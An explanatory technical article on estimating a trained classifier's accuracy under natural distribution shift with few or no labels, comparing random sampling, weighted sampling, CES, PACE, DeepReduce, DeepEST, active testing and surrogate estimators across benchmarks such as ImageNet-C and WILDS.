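# Estimating Model Accuracy with Few or No Labels under Natural Distribution Shift

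## What is being estimated, and what counts as a natural shift?

Accuracy estimation is the task of working out how often a trained classifier is right on new data when few or none of the new examples have labels. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as an animal species for a photograph, or "tumour" or "normal" for a patch of tissue. Its accuracy is the share of inputs it gets right. Developers usually measure accuracy on data they held back from training, and that figure remains a good guide as long as new data resemble the old. But the data often change, for example when a conservation group puts up cameras in a new forest, or when a second hospital adopts the model and stains its tissue slides differently. Researchers call such a change in the data a distribution shift, and it can lower accuracy before anyone notices.

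The direct remedy is to label the new data, which takes money and expert time. *Aries* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) cites a case in which experienced programmers needed more than 600 hours to label the code of four software libraries. Researchers in machine learning and in software testing have both looked for methods that need few or no labels, but the two fields use terms differently enough to cause confusion, especially the word "natural".

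### The task

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for estimation methods, defines the problem using a trained model whose parameters stay fixed, a labelled validation set that normally follows the same distribution as the training data, and an unlabelled test set that follows a different one. The goal is to estimate the model's accuracy on the test set or, failing that, to produce a score that rises and falls with it. The labelled data are called the *source data*, and the unlabelled test data are called the *target set*.

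If there is money for a few labels, someone has to decide which target examples to spend it on. That is test selection, and the right choice depends on what the labels are for. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, give formal definitions that make the conflict plain. For performance estimation, the best subset of a given size is the one whose accuracy lies closest to the accuracy of the whole target set. For fault detection, it is the subset on which the model's accuracy is *lowest*. (They also treat a third aim, choosing examples to retrain on, which has no bearing on estimation.)

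DeepGini, a widely used method for finding errors, shows how much that aim differs from estimating accuracy. It takes the probabilities p₁, p₂, … that the model gives to the classes, computes 1 − Σpᵢ² for each input, and selects the inputs with the highest values. An input scores 0.5 if the model splits its probability evenly between two classes, and 0.02 if the split is 99% to 1%. Labelling effort therefore goes to the inputs where the model's confidence is low, and many of those will be errors. Suppose the target set has 10,000 images, the model is right on 8,000 of them, and 60 of the 100 images with the highest scores turn out to be mistakes. The method has succeeded in finding errors, but those 100 images give an accuracy estimate of 40% when the true figure is 80%, unless the estimate is corrected for how the images were selected.

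Label-free estimation uses the model's outputs and the source data, but no target labels. The crudest version assumes that target accuracy equals source accuracy. *Aries*, a more refined method from Hu and colleagues, groups target images by how stable the model's prediction is when parts of the network are randomly switched off. It then assigns each group the accuracy of source images with the same stability.

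### What a random sample achieves

Before any of this there is an obvious thing to do, which is to draw *n* target examples at random, label them, and report the share the model gets right. Each draw is correct with probability *p*, the true accuracy, so the count of correct answers follows a binomial distribution and the reported share has standard error

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error describes the spread of the estimate. Papers more often report the average size of the miss, and for a bell-shaped distribution that is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard error. At 80% accuracy and 100 labels the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4.0 percentage points, and the mean absolute error is about 3.2 points. The same formula gives these average misses, in points, for other cases:

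| Labels | True accuracy 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Halving the error takes four times the labels. Drawing without replacement from a small target set reduces the error slightly, by under 3% for 100 labels out of 2,000. Because the labels come from the target set itself and the estimate uses no source data, a random sample is right on average under every kind of shift, an advantage that is hard to match.

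The error from labeling a random sample is the baseline for every other method. Zhang and colleagues test budgets of 50 to 200 labels, and Hu and colleagues test 50 to 180. With that many labels, a random sample's estimate for a model that is 80% accurate is off by two to five points on average. A selection method with an average error of three points on 100 labels therefore barely improves on random sampling at that accuracy. A label-free method with the same error saves 100 labels, provided its error stays that low on data nobody has checked.

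The "true" accuracy measured on a fixed, fully labeled target set is exact for that set, but it is only an estimate of accuracy on future data from the same source. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) puts the 95% confidence interval for a test set of 10,000 images at no more than about one percentage point either way.

### Absolute error, rank correlation and R-squared

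Absolute error, the simplest measure, is the gap between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, estimates of 75% and 65% both have an absolute error of 5 points, although the overestimate is more dangerous for someone about to deploy the model.

Many label-free methods do not output an accuracy at all. They output a score on some scale of its own, and absolute error makes no sense for it. What one can ask is whether the score puts models in the right order. Spearman's rank correlation answers that. Rank *m* models by score and again by true accuracy, let *d* be each model's difference between its two ranks, and compute

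ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1)).

The rank correlation ρ is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. Yu and colleagues compute ρ over many models on one target set, and count a method as effective on that set when ρ exceeds 0.7. One can also compute ρ over several target sets for a single model, which tests how well a method predicts where that model will fail, rather than which model to use on a given set.

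R-squared, the third common measure, is the share of the variation in true accuracy that a straight line through the scores accounts for. Yu and colleagues give good reasons to distrust it. On photographs of household and office objects, a label-free score called MaNo had an R-squared of 0.912 but a rank correlation of only 0.475, because a handful of models with accuracies below 40% strongly influenced the line. On paintings, a score called MDE had an R-squared of 0.881 but a rank correlation of −0.911, so the line fitted well but sloped in the wrong direction. R-squared is also lower when the relationship between score and accuracy is curved. A third method had an R-squared of 0.475 even though its rank correlation was 0.793.

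None of this shows whether an estimate is close to the true accuracy. Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, the standard collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and ran existing models on it. Suppose each model's accuracy on the old test set is used to estimate its accuracy on the new one. Their summary of results includes eight ImageNet models, whose accuracy on the old set ranges from 35.1% for a pre-neural method to 82.9% for the best network. Only the top two models, which are almost tied, change places on the new set, so the rank correlation is 0.98. Yet every estimate is at least 10 points too high, and the average error is 11.5 points. AlexNet, for instance, falls from 56.5% to 44.0%.

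The line that Recht and colleagues fitted, new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points, could be used to correct those estimates, but fitting it requires labels from the new test set, which the user does not have.

A method can also have a low average error but rank the models wrongly. If three models have true accuracies of 70%, 71% and 72% and a method estimates 72%, 71% and 70%, its average absolute error is only 1.3 points, but its ranking is exactly reversed. A good result on one measure therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on the other, and neither measure shows which predictions are wrong.

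### Kinds of shift

If *x* is an input and *y* is its correct label, a shift can change the distribution of inputs, P(x), the distribution of labels, P(y), or the relation between inputs and labels. Estimation methods differ in which of these changes they can handle.

**Covariate shift** means that P(x) changes while P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Camelyon17, one of ten datasets from real applications in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), comes close to this. The task is to predict whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue from one of five Dutch hospitals contains tumour. Hospitals stain their slides differently, so colours vary between them, but the stain doesn't affect whether a patch contains tumour. The benchmark also includes equal numbers of tumour and normal patches in every split, so the class proportions don't change.

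**Concept shift** means that P(y|x) itself changes, so the same input can have a different label in the target data. Camera traps, which photograph wildlife in short bursts when something moves, provide an example. According to Koh and colleagues, some ecologists label every frame of a burst with the animal that triggered it, even after the animal has gone, while others label each frame separately. A picture of bare undergrowth may then be labelled "ocelot" under the first practice and "empty" under the second. In their dataset, both practices are about equally common in the source and target data, so the inconsistency only adds label noise. If ecologists had labelled the source data one way and the target data the other, the difference would be a concept shift, and it could not be detected from the pictures alone.

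**Label shift** is a change in P(y) while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Zhang and colleagues produce label shift alone by resampling handwritten digits so that roughly 34% of the target set are zeros and only 2% each are sevens, eights and nines. The same thing happens naturally when a wildlife camera moves to a place with more deer and fewer big cats.

**Subpopulation shift** is a change in the shares of groups within the data, and it matters most when the model does badly on a group whose share grows. Koh and colleagues describe the data as a mixture of domains whose weights can differ between training and test. In their satellite-image dataset, FMoW, the groups are five world regions. On images from 2016 onwards, a standard model identifies the land or building type correctly 55.7% of the time in the Americas and 32.3% of the time in Africa. Its accuracy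 would be 53.4% on a target set with nine American images for every African one, and 44.0% on a set with equal numbers of each, even though the model itself is the same.

On held-out FMoW images from before 2013, the training period, the same kind of model scored 69.1% in Africa and 61.4% in the Americas. The source data alone would have made Africa look like one of the safer regions. Accuracy there fell on later images, in addition to any change in each region's share of the data.

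Shifts are usually mixed in this way. A new camera trap brings different vegetation and light (covariate shift) along with a different set of animals (label shift), and how much of each is present is unknown. The four categories rarely describe a real target set completely, so they are most useful for stating what a method assumes.

### Two meanings of "natural"

Hu and colleagues test *Aries* on CIFAR-10-C and Tiny-ImageNet-C, which they call a "natural robustness benchmark". Both consist of ordinary test images that software has degraded. The label surprises readers from machine learning, but Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, modelled the degradations on problems that cameras and weather cause. Gaussian noise appears in low light, motion blur appears when the camera moves quickly, and frost forms on a cold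 lens. They also contrasted these "common" corruptions with adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered by tiny amounts to fool one particular model, and a foggy picture does seem natural by comparison.

Hendrycks and Dietterich, however, generate the fog with a standard algorithm for random terrain and lay it over an existing photograph, whose content, framing and label stay the same. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift natural only if the dataset relies on unmodified images, and synthetic if someone altered existing images to test robustness. The fog is therefore synthetic by their definition. The difference matters because in their tests of 204 models, robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural ones.

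From here on, "natural" has the meaning Taori and colleagues give it, with a note wherever a source uses the word for corruptions. A source's field does not always indicate which meaning it uses. Zhang and colleagues, for example, publish in software engineering but separate corrupted data from natural data. Of the 26 papers on test selection they surveyed, 8 used corrupted data, 11 used adversarial data, and only 2 used natural shifts. A claim that a selection method "works under distribution shift" therefore usually rests on results from edited images.

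Hu and colleagues defend their choice by citing work that found corrupted images lie further from the original test data than real out-of-distribution images do. But distance is a weak argument, because a heavily blurred photo of a frog may lie very far from the original in a network's internal representation yet be a simpler problem for an estimator than a sharp photo of a frog in an unfamiliar pose.

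A natural shift can be planned. Crowd workers staged the photographs in ObjectNet according to instructions, and ImageNet-A contains only images that a particular model misclassified. Both count as natural because nobody edited the images.

### The main test sets

Ten target sets recur in this literature. The first seven are used with models trained on CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training images in ten classes) or ImageNet. The last three come from WILDS and have their own training data.

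| Target set | Source | What changed | Target examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10 | Software adds noise, blur, weather or digital artefacts (synthetic) | 19 corruptions × 50,000 |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet | The same kinds of edit (synthetic) | 19 corruptions × 250,000 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10 | New images, collected by the old recipe | 2,021 or 2,000, by version |
| ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet | New images, collected by the old recipe | 10,000 in each of three versions |
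| ObjectNet | ImageNet | Unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 18,574 in the 113 shared classes |
| ImageNet-R | ImageNet | Art, cartoons, toys and other renditions | 30,000 in 200 classes |
| ImageNet-A | ImageNet | Only photographs that fooled a ResNet-50 | 7,500 in 200 classes |
| iWildCam | WILDS | 48 new camera traps | 42,791 |
| FMoW | WILDS | Later years (2016–2018), with accuracy also reported by region | 22,108 |
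| Camelyon17 | WILDS | A fifth hospital | 85,054 |

The totals for the two corruption sets come from applying each corruption at several severities to the same test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich defined 15 main corruptions and four spare ones, each with five levels of severity. Papers test on different subsets of these images. Yu and colleagues, for example, use only the highest severity of ImageNet-C in their main comparison, while Hu and colleagues use 13 corruption types, so two error figures "on corruptions" may come from quite different images.

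CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2 are the mildest of the natural sets by design. Recht and colleagues went back to the original image sources, restricted the ImageNet search to uploads from a similar period, and followed the original labelling instructions. For CIFAR-10, two of them took the role of the student labellers. Accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They could recover the old ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images, which suggests that the shift lies in small details of how people accept or reject images, a change users would have no reason to suspect.

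ObjectNet differs more from ImageNet. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes it as a crowd-sourced dataset with controls over background, rotation and viewpoint. Only 113 of its 313 classes exist in ImageNet, so Taori and colleagues first recompute the source accuracy on those classes. Otherwise, part of the apparent shift would come from the difference in classes.

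*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) restricted the classes in ImageNet-R for a different reason. It explains that renditions of radiators, unlike those of strawberries, are hard to find, and that it would be unfair to ask annotators to distinguish a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier. ImageNet-R is natural in the sense used here because people drew or built the renditions. A version of ImageNet repainted by a style-transfer program would be synthetic, even if it looked similar.

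ImageNet-A needs the most caution. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) built the dataset by downloading many images for each class and removing any that a ResNet-50, a common network, classified correctly or for which it gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. An estimator that uses a ResNet-50's outputs is therefore tested on images selected because that network fails on them. Taori and colleagues saw the effect of this selection in their results. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score near chance on ImageNet-A, and accuracy climbs steeply above that level.

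The WILDS datasets are closer to real deployment, and on them the crudest estimate, which assumes that accuracy on the source data carries over, can be badly wrong. Koh and colleagues report that standard models on iWildCam average 75.7% on held-out photographs from familiar camera traps and 71.6% on photographs from new ones, so this estimate is 4.1 points too high. On FMoW it is 6.7 points too high. On Camelyon17 the models average 93.2% at the three training hospitals and 70.3% at the fifth hospital, so the estimate is almost 23 points too high.

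Accuracy overstates how well the iWildCam models perform, because about a third of the photographs contain no animal and a model can get many of those right. Koh and colleagues prefer macro F1, which weighs rare species as heavily as common ones and falls from 47.0 to 31.0 under the shift. Even an accuracy estimate that is right to within a point on iWildCam would not show a conservationist how well the model handles rare species.

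The Camelyon17 results are also a reason not to estimate accuracy at one hospital using labels from another. Koh and colleagues kept a fourth hospital for validation, where the same models averaged 84.9% accuracy. They chose the fifth hospital because its slides looked the most different, and accuracy there had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten training runs that differed only in their random seed.

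## How do methods that label a small sample estimate accuracy?

Before labelling anything, a developer already has the model's prediction, confidence, and hidden-layer outputs for every image in the target set. Random sampling doesn't use this information. Several methods use it to choose which images to label, aiming for a closer estimate from the same number of labels. They rely on different signals, but under a shift it matters most whether the final estimate accounts for how each image was selected.

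### Unequal chances, and how to correct for them

Suppose a target set has 1,000 images. The model is uncertain about 200 of them and gets 50% right. It is confident about the other 800 and gets 87.5% right, so its true accuracy is 80%. A tester who can label 100 images expects to find most mistakes where the model is uncertain, so they label 80 images from that group and 20 from the other, picking at random within each. On average, the model will be right on 40 of the 80 and 17.5 of the 20, so the raw share of correct answers averages 57.5%, which is 22.5 points too low.

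The tester can repair this by weighting each group by its size: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 87.5% = 80%. The same correction works image by image. Each uncertain image had a chance of 80/200 = 0.4 of entering the sample, and each confident image had a chance of 20/800 = 0.025. Dividing by these chances makes each labelled uncertain image count as 2.5 images and each confident one as 40. In general, if image *i* enters the sample with chance πᵢ, and cᵢ is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, the estimate is

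(1/N) Σ cᵢ/πᵢ,

where *N* is the size of the target set and the sum runs over the labelled images. This is inverse-probability weighting. An image enters with chance πᵢ and then counts 1/πᵢ times, so on average it contributes exactly cᵢ, and the estimate is right on average.

As with a random sample, this holds under every kind of shift. It needs only that the tester know every πᵢ and that none of them be zero. A tester who never labels images with confidence above 0.9 breaks the second condition, and no weighting can recover the mistakes among those images. (Some versions divide by the sum of the weights instead of *N*, which introduces a slight bias that shrinks as the sample grows.)

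An estimate that is right on average can still miss badly on any one sample. For the example above, the spread depends on how the tester splits the 100 labels:

| Uncertain / confident labels | Raw accuracy, on average | Weighted accuracy, on average | Standard error of weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 80 | 80.0% | 80% | 3.7 points |
| 27 / 73 | 77.4% | 80% | 3.6 points |
| 50 / 50 | 68.8% | 80% | 4.0 points |
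| 80 / 20 | 57.5% | 80% | 6.0 points |

These figures ignore the small gain from drawing without replacement. A plain random sample of 100 has a standard error of 4.0 points, so the 80/20 split is worse than random sampling, even with the right weights. Each mistake among the 20 confident images lowers the estimate by 4 points. About 7% of samples contain no such mistake. The estimate is then near 90%, and the tester would compute a standard error of only about 1 point. The best split, 27/73, lowers the standard error by less than half a point compared with plain random sampling.

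### Matching the target set without weights

Cross-entropy-based sampling, or CES, takes a different route. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, designed it to make the labelled sample a miniature of the target set, as seen through the network's last hidden layer. That layer turns each image into a list of numbers, one per neuron. CES cuts each neuron's range into 20 equal sections and compares the share of the target set in each section, P_S(z), with the share of the sample, P_T(z). The measure is the cross-entropy,

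−Σ P_S(z) log P_T(z),

averaged over the neurons. It is lowest when the shares agree. If a neuron has two sections holding 70% and 30% of the target set, a sample split 50/50 scores 0.69 and a sample split 70/30 scores 0.61.

The algorithm begins with 30 random images. It then draws 300 random groups of five, computes the cross-entropy that would result from adding each group, and adds the group with the lowest value. It repeats this step until the budget runs out. The estimate is the share of the labelled images that the model gets right.

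Li and colleagues' argument that this estimate is unbiased depends on the sample reproducing the joint distribution of all the neurons. A hundred images are too few to do that, and the algorithm matches each neuron separately, as if the neurons were independent. Images also have unequal and unknown chances of being selected, so a tester cannot correct the estimate by weighting them. The plain average is then close to the true accuracy only if images that look alike in the hidden layer are about equally likely to be misclassified, or if any differences happen to cancel. The random start limits any bias at small budgets, because 30 of the first 50 labels come from a random draw, but with 180 labels the random share falls to a sixth.

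Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *Practical Accuracy Estimation for Efficient Deep Neural Network Testing*, objected that CES can select different images each time it runs and that its selections are hard to interpret. Their method, PACE, first describes each image by a set of features, which can be the raw pixels, the output of the first layer, the output of the last hidden layer, or the model's class probabilities. It scales every feature to run from 0 to 1, then groups the images with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions and does not need to know the number of groups in advance. HDBSCAN defines the distance between two images as the largest of the ordinary distance between them and the distance from each to its own *k*-th nearest neighbour. This pushes isolated images further from the rest, and some end up in no group.

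PACE takes prototypes from each group in proportion to the group's size. It finds them with MMD-critic, an algorithm that people otherwise use to explain a dataset through its most representative examples. It separately selects images that belong to no group, favouring variety. The tester labels both sets and uses the model's accuracy on them as the estimate.

The proportions resemble those of the weighted example, but a prototype is not a random member of its group. Suppose a group has 100 photographs of frogs. The model gets the 80 in ordinary poses right and the 20 in odd poses, which lie at the edge of the group, wrong. Five prototypes could easily all show ordinary poses, which would put the group's accuracy at 100% instead of 80%. Five random picks would all show ordinary poses about a third of the time, but their estimates would be right on average. Chen and colleagues consider it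 an advantage that PACE is deterministic. This makes a result reproducible, but it also means that repeated runs cannot reveal an unlucky choice.

*Cost-Effective Testing of a Deep Learning Model through Input Reduction*, by Zhou, Li and colleagues, introduces DeepReduce. Its first step is based on software testing, where engineers check that their tests exercise every part of a program. For a neural network, DeepReduce measures neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test image. A greedy algorithm finds a small subset of the target set with the same coverage as the whole set.

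In its second phase, DeepReduce adds images one at a time to make the subset's final-layer outputs resemble those of the target set. For each neuron, it finds the range of outputs that the subset under-represents most. Among the images that fall into the most of these ranges, it adds the one that brings the two distributions closest. It stops when the remaining difference falls below a threshold, so the tester does not directly choose how many images to label. Zhou and colleagues found that it kept 7.5% of the test data on average, which would be 750 labels for a set of 10,000. With that many labels, a random sample's accuracy estimate would be off by about one percentage point on average if the model is 80% to 90% accurate.

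Images that activate rarely used neurons may well be unusual and hard, and if so, the first phase lowers the raw accuracy. The second phase can offset this only to the extent that the outputs differ between right and wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues argue that similar output distributions usually lead to similar accuracy, but a set with many confident mistakes can have the same outputs as a set with none.

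Even without a shift, the performance of CES and PACE depends on the choice of features. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, ran both methods on ordinary test data with features from different hidden layers. The methods beat random selection only with hand-picked layers, and a poor choice of layer could make them worse than random selection. A user with a new target set cannot find the right layer without labels.

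### Looking for errors and weighting the result

DeepEST also comes from software testing, but it selects images at random with known probabilities. In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) wanted to use the same labels to estimate accuracy and to find mistakes that developers can use to improve the model. The method scores how likely the model is to misclassify each image, using low confidence or the distance between the image's activations and those of the training data. A combined version treats the confidence multiplied by one minus the scaled distance as the probability of a correct prediction.

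The first image is a random pick. For each later pick, the algorithm favours images with high error scores with probability 0.8, and otherwise draws from all the unlabelled images equally. The random part guarantees every image at least a fifth of the chance it would have in a simple random draw. After each label, the algorithm estimates the error rate as

z = (E + y/q)/N,

where *E* is the number of mistakes found earlier, *y* is 1 if the new image is a mistake and 0 if not, and *q* is the chance the new image had at that step. The images labelled earlier count once each, because their outcomes are known, and the new image stands in for all the rest. The final accuracy estimate is one minus the average of these values.

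Without its weights, DeepEST can greatly underestimate accuracy. In one experiment, Guerriero and colleagues tested a network that made 95 mistakes on 10,000 handwritten digits, a true accuracy of 99.05%. With confidence as the score, 200 labels found an average of 44.6 of the 95 mistakes, compared with 1.9 for a random sample of the same size. Without weights, those 200 labels would give an accuracy of 77.7%. The weights also matter when reading later comparisons, because Zhang and colleagues define estimated accuracy as the accuracy on the selected set and mention no weighting. If they scored DeepEST that way, they measured the accuracy of its raw sample, which is not DeepEST's estimate.

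*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) applies the same principle, making each image's chance of being chosen for labeling proportional to its expected loss. When the aim is to estimate accuracy, the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the expected loss is the probability that the model is wrong. Because the model's own probabilities are a poor guide to its mistakes, a second model, called the surrogate, estimates this probability. If the model predicts "frog" and the surrogate gives "frog" a probability of 0.7, the expected loss is 0.3.

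After each label, the tester can retrain the surrogate and draw again. When the tester draws *M* images from a target set of *N*, the *m*-th image, which had chance *q* at its turn, gets the weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

If all the remaining images have the same chance of being picked, then *q* = 1/(N − m + 1) and *v* = 1, and the estimate is the plain average of a random sample. An image with ten times that chance gets a weight of about 0.1, provided the budget is much smaller than the target set. The estimated error rate is the sum of the weights of the wrong predictions, divided by *M*.

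Ideally, the tester would draw only from the model's mistakes, giving each an equal chance. If there were 200 mistakes in 1,000 images, the first draw would have *q* = 1/200 and a weight of 1/(1,000 × 1/200) = 0.2, so a single label would give the exact error rate of 20%. Nobody can do this without already knowing which images the model gets wrong, but the example shows why a good surrogate helps.

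Even a surrogate with accurate error probabilities may save few labels. In the 1,000-image example, suppose it correctly gives each uncertain image a 50% chance of being wrong and each confident image 12.5%. Active testing would then be four times as likely to draw a given uncertain image as a given confident one, which would split the labels about evenly between the groups. The standard error would be 4.0 points, the same as for a random sample. Kossen and colleagues describe sampling in proportion to expected loss as the best achievable rule, but sampling in proportion to the square root of the error probability gives a slightly lower standard error here, 3.7 points. To save many labels, active testing needs a target set with many images that the model almost certainly classifies correctly, so that it can spend few labels on them. This is consistent with Kossen and colleagues' results without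 a shift, where active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on CIFAR-10, where the model was over 90% accurate, but about half as many on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was below 80%.

The surrogate also has to differ from the model. Kossen and colleagues trained a network on only 250 pictures of clothing. When they used the network's own uncertainty to choose which test pictures to label, their estimates of its loss were worse than with random sampling. A random forest, a much simpler kind of model, was the best surrogate they tried, apparently because it made different mistakes from the network.

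### What a shift does to the weights

Weighting keeps the estimate correct on average under a shift, but its typical error depends on whether the error scores still predict the model's mistakes. In the example of the 1,000 images, if the model's accuracy on the confident ones falls from 87.5% to 70%, its true accuracy overall is 66%. A tester who labels 80 uncertain and 20 confident images then gets, on average, a raw accuracy of 54% and a weighted accuracy of 66%. But the standard error of the weighted estimate rises from 6.0 to 8.3 points, while a random sample's rises only from 4.0 to 4.7. The tester would need about three times as many labels to match random sampling, because most of the mistakes are now among the confident images, which have few labels and large weights.

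Li and colleagues observed this when they tested CES alongside a weighted method that sorts the target set by the model's confidence. The 80% of images with the highest confidence got 20% of the labels, and the next 10% and the last 10% got 40% each. On ordinary handwritten digits, the method's variance was between 0.20 and 0.38 times that of random sampling. They then trained three networks on digits with two of the labels swapped, such as 8 and 0, and tested them on correctly labelled digits. These networks gave confident wrong answers for about a fifth of the images, and the method's variance rose to between 2.9 and 3.8 times that of random sampling.

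If mistakes are equally common at every level of confidence, this split of the labels multiplies the variance by 0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25, which is close to that figure. So swapping the labels made confidence almost uninformative. This was an artificial concept shift, made by editing labels, and natural shifts rarely make confidence that uninformative. But the result does show how much relying too heavily on confidence when sampling can increase the variance.

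In the same tests, CES, which uses no weights, needed about half as many labels as random sampling. This is probably because zeros and eights still form distinct groups in the hidden layer even when the network swaps their labels. A sample with the same share of each digit as the full dataset then has about the same share of mistakes. Features can therefore help estimate accuracy even when confidence is no longer reliable, but the user has to assume that the mistakes follow groups that are still distinct in the hidden layer.

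DeepEST and active testing both limit how much a bad score can distort the estimate. Kossen and colleagues give every image at least a fifth of the chance it would have under random sampling, which keeps the weights below about five. With 100 labels, one confident mistake can still add 5 points to the estimated error rate, compared with 1 point in a random sample. In the worst case, every mistake is on an image that the surrogate predicts the model will get right. For a model that is 80% accurate, the variance is then about six times that of random sampling, and the standard error is nearly 10 points instead of 4.

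Such mistakes are rare, so a summary of many trials can hide them. Kossen and colleagues mostly report median squared errors, and an occasional wild estimate barely changes a median. In an appendix they average the logarithm of the squared error, which also reduces the influence of large errors. In later work they acknowledge that the weighted estimate sometimes has high variance on CIFAR-10 when they average the squared errors directly.

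### Predicting the unlabelled images

The later *Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) drops the weights. It uses the surrogate to predict the loss on every image in the target set, labelled or not, and averages the predictions. The accuracy estimate is the average probability that the surrogate gives to the model's predicted class. The new labels serve only to train the surrogate. An early label with an unlucky weight can no longer distort the result, and the tester can choose images to label by any rule, including a deterministic one.

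Their own rule selects images for which the surrogate's predictions are uncertain and a label could change the estimated loss. A surrogate usually consists of several networks or several versions of one network, and disagreement between them suggests that a label would be informative. The rule multiplies this disagreement by the loss the model would incur under each possible label, so the tester labels few images that would improve the surrogate but barely change the loss estimate.

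This approach gives up the guarantee. The estimate now depends on how well the surrogate models the target set, as Kossen and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis. They divide the error into three parts, which come from the limited number of target images, the limits of the surrogate's design, and imperfect training. In their shift experiment, the first two parts made up 0.00013% and 0.031% of the total error at the first label.

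For that experiment they trained a model on 2,000 handwritten digits with no sevens, then estimated its loss on 60,000 digits that included sevens in their usual proportion. This is an extreme label shift, and a surrogate trained on the same source data has no training on sevens either. When they never retrained the surrogate, neither the surrogate estimator nor the weighted estimator beat random sampling, however many labels they used. When they regularly retrained it on the new labels, the surrogate estimator had a lower average squared error than random sampling or the weighted estimator, whose error occasionally spiked when a sampled digit was ambiguous or mislabelled.

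Without a shift, the surrogate needed no target labels. Kossen and colleagues trained networks on 40,000 images from CIFAR-10 and two similar collections, and did not update the surrogates during testing. The surrogate estimates were still closer to the true loss than weighted estimates that used up to 50 labels. The result with the missing sevens is the reason not to rely on this when the target data may have changed.

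## Do these sampling methods beat random choice on shifted data?

On the evidence so far, these sampling methods don't beat random choice on shifted data. In the widest comparison yet, Zhang and colleagues tested random choice and 14 other ways of choosing test data. On average, none of the 14 estimated classifiers' accuracy more closely than random choice did. The study is also one of very few on test selection to include natural shifts. However, the leading methods are nearly tied, the shifts are mostly mild, and DeepEST's score is much worse than it should be.

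### Fifteen methods in thirty settings

Zhang and colleagues used handwritten digits (MNIST), film reviews (IMDb), Android apps that may be malware (AndroZoo), and road images from which a network predicts a steering angle (Udacity). They tested 13 models in 13 settings with ordinary test data and 17 with shifted data. The shifted data had corruptions, adversarial changes or altered class proportions, or came from later years or different collections. Each shifted target set was half original examples and half shifted ones. Each method chose 50, 100, 150 and 200 examples, and the model's accuracy on those examples served as the estimate. They ran methods with a random element three times and averaged the results.

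These are the mean absolute errors, in percentage points, for the 22 of 30 settings where the task is classification. The figures for CES, PACE and DeepReduce are calculated from the averages and individual results in the study's tables.

| Method | Designed for | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 1.97 |
| STD | Finding errors | 2.16 |
| GD | Finding errors | 2.19 |
| CES | Estimating accuracy | 3.3 |
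| PACE | Estimating accuracy | 3.6 |
| DeepReduce | Estimating accuracy | 7.9 |
| DeepEST | Both | 22.68 |
| DeepGini | Finding errors | 35.87 |
| DSA | Finding errors | 73.07 |

STD (standard deviation) and GD (geometric diversity) use features from a separate, pretrained network to choose a varied set of examples. DSA (distance-based surprise adequacy) chooses examples whose activations lie far from training examples of the predicted class and close to those of another class. It is very good at finding errors. Of the 125 examples it chose on average, the model got 105 wrong. Its accuracy estimates are poor because it selects so many errors.

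CES and PACE usually performed close to random choice but sometimes had large errors. CES was off by 22 points on a digit set that was half adversarial, and by 2.4 points on average in its other settings. PACE was off by 9 to 12 points in four settings with shifted apps or reviews, and by about 2 points on average in the other 18. Neither method can correct for the lopsided samples behind these errors, and the user gets no warning of them.

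### The natural shifts

To create natural shifts, Zhang and colleagues replaced half of each target set with data from another collection: EMNIST for the digits, Dave for the road images, Drebin for the apps and Customer Review for the film reviews. They list apps from 2018 and 2019 separately, as a "temporal" shift from the 2017 apps in the source data, but a change in collection date is also a natural shift in the sense used here. The table gives the errors for the four collections and the 2019 apps. All are measured except the random-choice error for EMNIST, which is the expected error from the binomial formula.

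| Target set | Model accuracy | Random | GD | STD | CES | PACE | DeepReduce | DeepEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST + EMNIST | 92.8% | 2.0 (expected) | 2.80 | 2.17 | 3.32 | 3.29 | 3.70 | 35.34 |
| Udacity + Dave | 98.4% | 0.73 | 1.49 | 1.81 | 4.78 | 1.12 | 0.62 | 2.06 |
| AndroZoo + Drebin | 84.5% | 2.50 | 5.12 | 3.79 | 2.71 | 2.92 | 18.45 | 13.50 |
| IMDb + Customer Review | 78.9% | 3.06 | 1.89 | 5.04 | 1.46 | 1.14 | 17.22 | 15.68 |
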